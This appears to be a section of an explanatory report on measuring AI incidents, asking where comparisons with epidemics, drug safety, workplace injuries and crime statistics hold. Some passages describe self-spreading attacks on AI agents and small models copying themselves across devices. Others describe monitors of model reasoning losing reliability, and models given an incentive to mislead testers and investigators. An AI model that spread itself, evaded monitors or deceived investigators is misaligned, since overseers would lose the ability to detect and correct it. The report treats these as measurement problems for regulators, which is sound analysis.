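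## Where does the comparison with epidemics fail?

An infected person can infect others, who infect others in turn, but most AI incidents do not cause further incidents. If a facial recognition match leads police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, his arrest does not cause another one in Chicago. AI incidents therefore usually have no counterpart to the reproduction number, *R*. The AIID recorded 1.55 times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2024, but this does not mean that each incident led to 1.55 more.

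Without contagion, safety gains do not compound. Suppose a disease causes 1,000 new infections in one generation and R is 1.1. Ten generations later, it will cause about 2,600 new infections in a generation. If masks cut R by 20%, to 0.88, it will cause about 280, which is 89% fewer. But a developer that cuts its incident rate by 20% has 20% fewer incidents, no matter how much time passes. There is also no threshold, like an R of 1, below which incidents die out on their own.

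Much of the statistics borrowed from epidemiology still applies to AI incidents because it doesn't assume contagion. Incomplete detection lowers a count in the same way whether or not one incident causes another. Biologists, for example, estimate fish populations by comparing overlapping catches, and the method doesn't require one fish's capture to cause another's. People can also react to published counts of events that aren't contagious, such as burglaries or plane crashes, so the loop from incident counts to public pressure to developers' conduct is still possible.

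Epidemiologists also study many harms that don't spread from person to person. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes studying AI the way epidemiologists study other environmental and behavioural exposures. It predicts that even this analogy will fail in some respects.

### Incidents that do spread

A fraudster who hears of a successful deepfake scam may copy it. If that happens often, one incident does lead to others, and publicity could increase the danger by teaching people the method. Deepfake fraud is the most likely example, but the rise in AIID deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues found could equally come from better software or more users. To estimate R for scams, investigators would need to find out who copied whom, for instance by tracing reused scripts and payment accounts.

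A flaw in a widely used model can cause similar failures in hundreds of products within days. This is closer to food poisoning from a single factory than to an epidemic, because the failures don't spread from one product to another, though the curve may look similar. Epidemiologists call this kind of food poisoning a common-source outbreak, and they respond by finding what the victims have in common and removing it. An AI regulator could do the same if incident reports listed the underlying model as well as the product.

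The comparison with epidemics holds most clearly for self-spreading software, where R has its ordinary meaning. *E-UDE* (2026), which models the spread of malware, cites Kermack and McKendrick's epidemic theory alongside a 1988 paper on the epidemiology of computer viruses and a 2002 model of the Code Red worm.

*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on AI agents and projected how it would spread among 40,000 of them. If each agent interacted with five others per cycle, an infected agent would at first infect 2 to 4.2 others per cycle, depending on its language model. If operators cleaned up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infected share of the population would settle at 95% or more. If they cleaned up half, it would settle at 37% to 58%.

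Some agents blocked the harmful commands but passed the attack on, like people who spread a virus without symptoms. A regulator who counted only damage would miss these agents. The infection rates come from experiments, but the projection assumes five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle and half of infected agents cleaned up, the projected outbreak died out.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's account of its own experiments, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. They expect such a model to spread slowly, doubling its numbers in a matter of days. Even if doubling took four days, one copy could become about 1,000 in 40 days. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, Mogensen (2026) reports that the AI-powered worm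 researchers demonstrated in June ran only in an isolated virtual environment. If something similar escaped, a regulator would need contact tracing, estimates of R and the other epidemic tools that are useless for wrongful arrests.

### One fault, thousands of incidents

Incidents that don't cause one another can still share a cause. Paeth and colleagues point out that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people. The AIID's editors have proposed calling such repeats "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same systems and causes and similar harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

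Most of the estimates and their margins of error depend on incidents being independent, and incidents that share a cause are not. In the following example, there are 1,000 incidents a year on average. They either happen independently or come from an average of ten faults a year, each of which causes 100 incidents.

| How incidents arise and enter the record | Average reports | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
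| Independent incidents, each with a 10% chance of being recorded | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| Ten faults, with a 10% chance of recording each incident | 100 | 35 to 165 |
| Ten faults, with a 10% chance of discovering each fault and then recording all its incidents | 100 | 0 to 300 |

A regulator who assumed independence would take a count of 160 as strong evidence of greater danger, even though chance could easily produce it. In the last row, more than a third of years would have a count of zero.

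Comparisons between lists have the same problem. In the earlier example, companies reported 120 incidents, hospitals recorded 80, and 24 were on both lists, which gave an estimate of 400. Suppose each fault caused eight incidents, and each list contained either all or none of them. The lists then cover 15 and 10 faults, with three in common. If the lists had by chance shared two faults, the estimate would have been 600, and if they had shared four, it would have been 300. The regulator should therefore estimate the number of faults first and multiply by the incidents per fault.

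Shared causes are less of a problem for a random audit of logs. If auditors choose each session separately, the margin of error for that year's total is the same whether or not the incidents share a cause. But that total is a less reliable guide to the next year's, which a single new fault could change completely.

### A few firms instead of millions of people

In an epidemic, millions of people decide whether to take a test or stay at home, and their differences largely average out, so no one person's decision has much effect on the national detection rate. Only a handful of companies make the corresponding decisions about the most advanced AI.

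Suppose five developers have 200 incidents each. Four of them record 10% and the fifth, which searches its logs thoroughly, records 60%. The public sees 200 reports, 80 from the first four and 120 from the fifth, which is 20% of all incidents. If a manager at the fifth developer cuts its search to the level of the others, the industry's count halves to 100, even though no developer has become safer.

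Recorded agent incidents are already concentrated in a few companies' products. Of the 253 incidents collected in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 53 involve Anthropic's products and 50 involve OpenAI's. The paper suggests that these numbers reflect the size and openness of each company's user base, and they include incidents from the companies' own tests. These counts are therefore poor evidence of which company's agents are more dangerous.

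Developers also see the data before anyone else. In a model with an alarm function, people learn of the danger from the published count, but OpenAI halted its cybersecurity tests two days before the public heard about the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can change their conduct because of what they know privately, while the public count stays the same. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they have little incentive to share some of what they learn about causes. Unlike most patients, they may also gain from keeping the count low.

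Because there are so few AI developers, a smooth alarm function fitted to the whole industry is of little use, but estimates for individual companies are still valid. The small number also lets a regulator ask each developer how it searches for incidents and what it changed after the last one, which no health authority could ask of a million people.

### No test settles what counts

A laboratory test can usually establish whether someone has an infection, although it is sometimes wrong. No such test is possible for AI incidents, because whether an event counts as one depends on a definition and on a judgement about cause.

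The detection rate can depend heavily on how an incident is defined. If 50 of 100 injuries are on record, the rate is 50%. If the definition also includes 900 near misses, ten of them on record, the rate falls to 6% (60 of 1,000). The AIAAIC Repository's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers only an event that "becomes public". Taken literally, that rules out unreported incidents and makes the detection rate 100%.

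Even with a fixed definition, people have to interpret each case. The coding instructions for *Whose Risks Count?* exclude harm that someone only feared, but treat harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, two labellers using the same guide disagreed on 134 of the incidents when assigning details such as root cause and type of harm, though this does not mean they disagreed about whether those events were incidents.

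Epidemiologists can correct a survey for a test's error rates because they can check the test against people whose infection status they know. Reviewers of AI incidents often have no set of cases whose causes are known, so a regulator can measure how often reviewers agree but not how often they are right. Health authorities deal with uncertain diagnoses by separating suspected, probable and confirmed cases. An AI regulator could likewise publish separate counts for alleged incidents, incidents in which AI probably contributed, and incidents in which investigators have confirmed its role.

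Cause is the harder problem. Paeth and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Epidemiologists face this with smoking, since doctors often can't say whether tobacco caused a particular patient's lung cancer. They compare smokers with similar non-smokers and estimate how many of the cancers are due to smoking:

**share due to the exposure = (rate among exposed − rate among unexposed) ÷ rate among exposed**

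If 12 in 10,000 chatbot users went to hospital after harming themselves, compared with 10 in 10,000 otherwise similar people who did not use chatbots, researchers could attribute about 17% of the users' cases to chatbots without deciding which ones. But people who confide in chatbots may already be lonelier or more distressed than those who do not, which would inflate the estimate. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* notes that nobody has yet established the long-term studies linking AI use to health that this comparison would need.

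### New versions and unequal harms

AI systems can change faster than viruses. Viruses mutate, and the detection of COVID-19 changed within months, but a developer can replace the model behind a product for every user in a day. Use can also grow quickly. Matias and Zhang report that Muse, an agent system Meta released in September 2026, soon had more than four million users.

Incident reports often arrive too late to keep up with new releases. Abraham and colleagues calculated an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AIID. If a developer released a new version every three months, a report with that delay would describe a version the developer had already replaced. A single incident can also span several versions if the harm continues long enough.

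Frequent releases leave little time to collect evidence on each version. Suppose a product receives ten incident reports a month and its developer replaces it every three months, so each version gets about 30 reports. A new version with a 30% lower incident rate would get about 21, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five even if the rate had not changed. Last year's detection rate may not apply to the new version, which may fail in ways that users notice less easily.

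Incidents can still be compared within a version if every report records the version number. A developer could also release a new version to a random half of its users and compare the two halves over the same weeks, which would keep media attention and reporting rules the same for both. Long-term trends are harder to measure because the categories change too. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification based on the technology of a decade ago would put most of today's incidents under "other".

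The harm per incident also varies much more than the harm per infection. A COVID-19 infection could cause no symptoms or kill, but it could directly kill only the person infected. A single AI incident could waste a minute of someone's time or, in the worst case, kill thousands of people. Even if every incident were recorded, the count alone would not measure the total harm.

| | First year | Second year |
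|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents, at $1,000 each | 990 | 580 |
| Serious incidents, at $1 million each | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of a $10 billion catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% |
| Count if no catastrophe happens | 1,000 | 600 |
| Expected harm | $21 million | $121 million |

The count falls by 40% while expected harm rises almost sixfold. Most of the increase comes from an event with a 1% chance of happening that year, so even a complete record of the year's incidents would probably not include it.

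A regulator can still count minor and serious incidents separately and estimate a detection rate for each. But correcting the counts won't reveal the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The regulator would need tests of what AI systems can do, evidence about how well safeguards work, and reports of near misses to estimate that risk.

### Detection may be getting worse

Detection of COVID-19 generally improved as tests became available, but detection of misbehaviour by AI agents could get worse. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study that tested frontier models before release, reports that many of the properties that let monitors reliably catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute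 had expected.

If monitors catch 60% of 1,000 incidents in one year and 40% of 1,400 the next, the number caught falls from 600 to 560 even though the actual number rises by 40%. This fall would be especially misleading because people expect newer models to be safer.

The institute's finding comes from tests of models, so it does not show whether, or how far, the detection rate for real incidents has fallen. It also has little bearing on robotaxi crashes or deepfake scams, which people discover without reading a model's reasoning. The danger is greatest with agents working inside a developer's network, where there may be no outside witness.

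Log audits also depend on reviewers being able to tell from an agent's actions and reasoning what it was trying to do. If they no longer can, a random sample will be just as hard to interpret as the full logs. The regulator would have to use planted incidents to measure the reviewers' catch rate again for each new model, and even that may not be enough. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Epidemic testing doesn't have this problem because a virus cannot behave differently in response to being tested, although it can mutate so that a test misses it.

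Human reports therefore remain important. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that closed its complaints channel because it trusted its monitors might never hear about many of the incidents they miss.

### Drug safety, workplace injuries and crime

Drug safety is a closer model for harm from a particular company's product. A few manufacturers receive many of the reports, nobody may know exactly how many people took the drug, and doctors often cannot tell whether it caused a patient's illness. Drug regulators have a way to look for warning signs without knowing exposure. They compare the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for others:

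**proportional reporting ratio = share of this product's reports that concern the harm ÷ the same share for other products**

Suppose 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot concern self-harm, compared with 100 of 2,000 about its competitors. The shares are 20% and 5%, so the ratio is 4. If people had reported only half as many of the first chatbot's incidents of every kind, 20 of its 100 reports would concern self-harm, and the ratio would still be 4. But a burst of news stories about self-harm involving that chatbot would raise the ratio even if nothing else had changed. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how often the harm occurs.

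Drug safety also has the problem of missing reports. The typical study of voluntary reporting found that 94% of side effects were missing, so registries that rely on it can't show the amount of harm directly, although Mengesha and colleagues include drug-safety registries among the authoritative sources that can. A drug also usually keeps the same active ingredient for years, so its regulator has much longer to collect evidence than an AI regulator has for each version of a model.

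Workplace injuries are a better comparison than epidemics for agents that misbehave inside a developer's network. The employer controls the workplace and often keeps the injury record, so it can lower the count by preventing injuries or by not recording them. American statisticians divide injuries by hours worked, which lets them compare large and small employers. Developers could similarly report control incidents per million hours of agent activity. Workplace inspectors can arrive unannounced, examine records and talk to staff. However, an injured worker usually knows about the injury and can contradict the employer's record, while an agent's misconduct may leave no victim who could do so.

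Crime statistics are a good model for counting scams, deepfakes and other deliberate misuse, because offenders try to avoid detection and change their methods when the police discover them. Many victims also never report the crime, so criminologists compare police records with surveys of victims. To account for severity, Statistics Canada publishes an index that weights each type of crime by the sentences courts impose, so a murder counts for far more than a stolen bicycle. An AI regulator could weight incidents by injuries or financial losses, but it would have to choose the weights without decades of court decisions to draw on.
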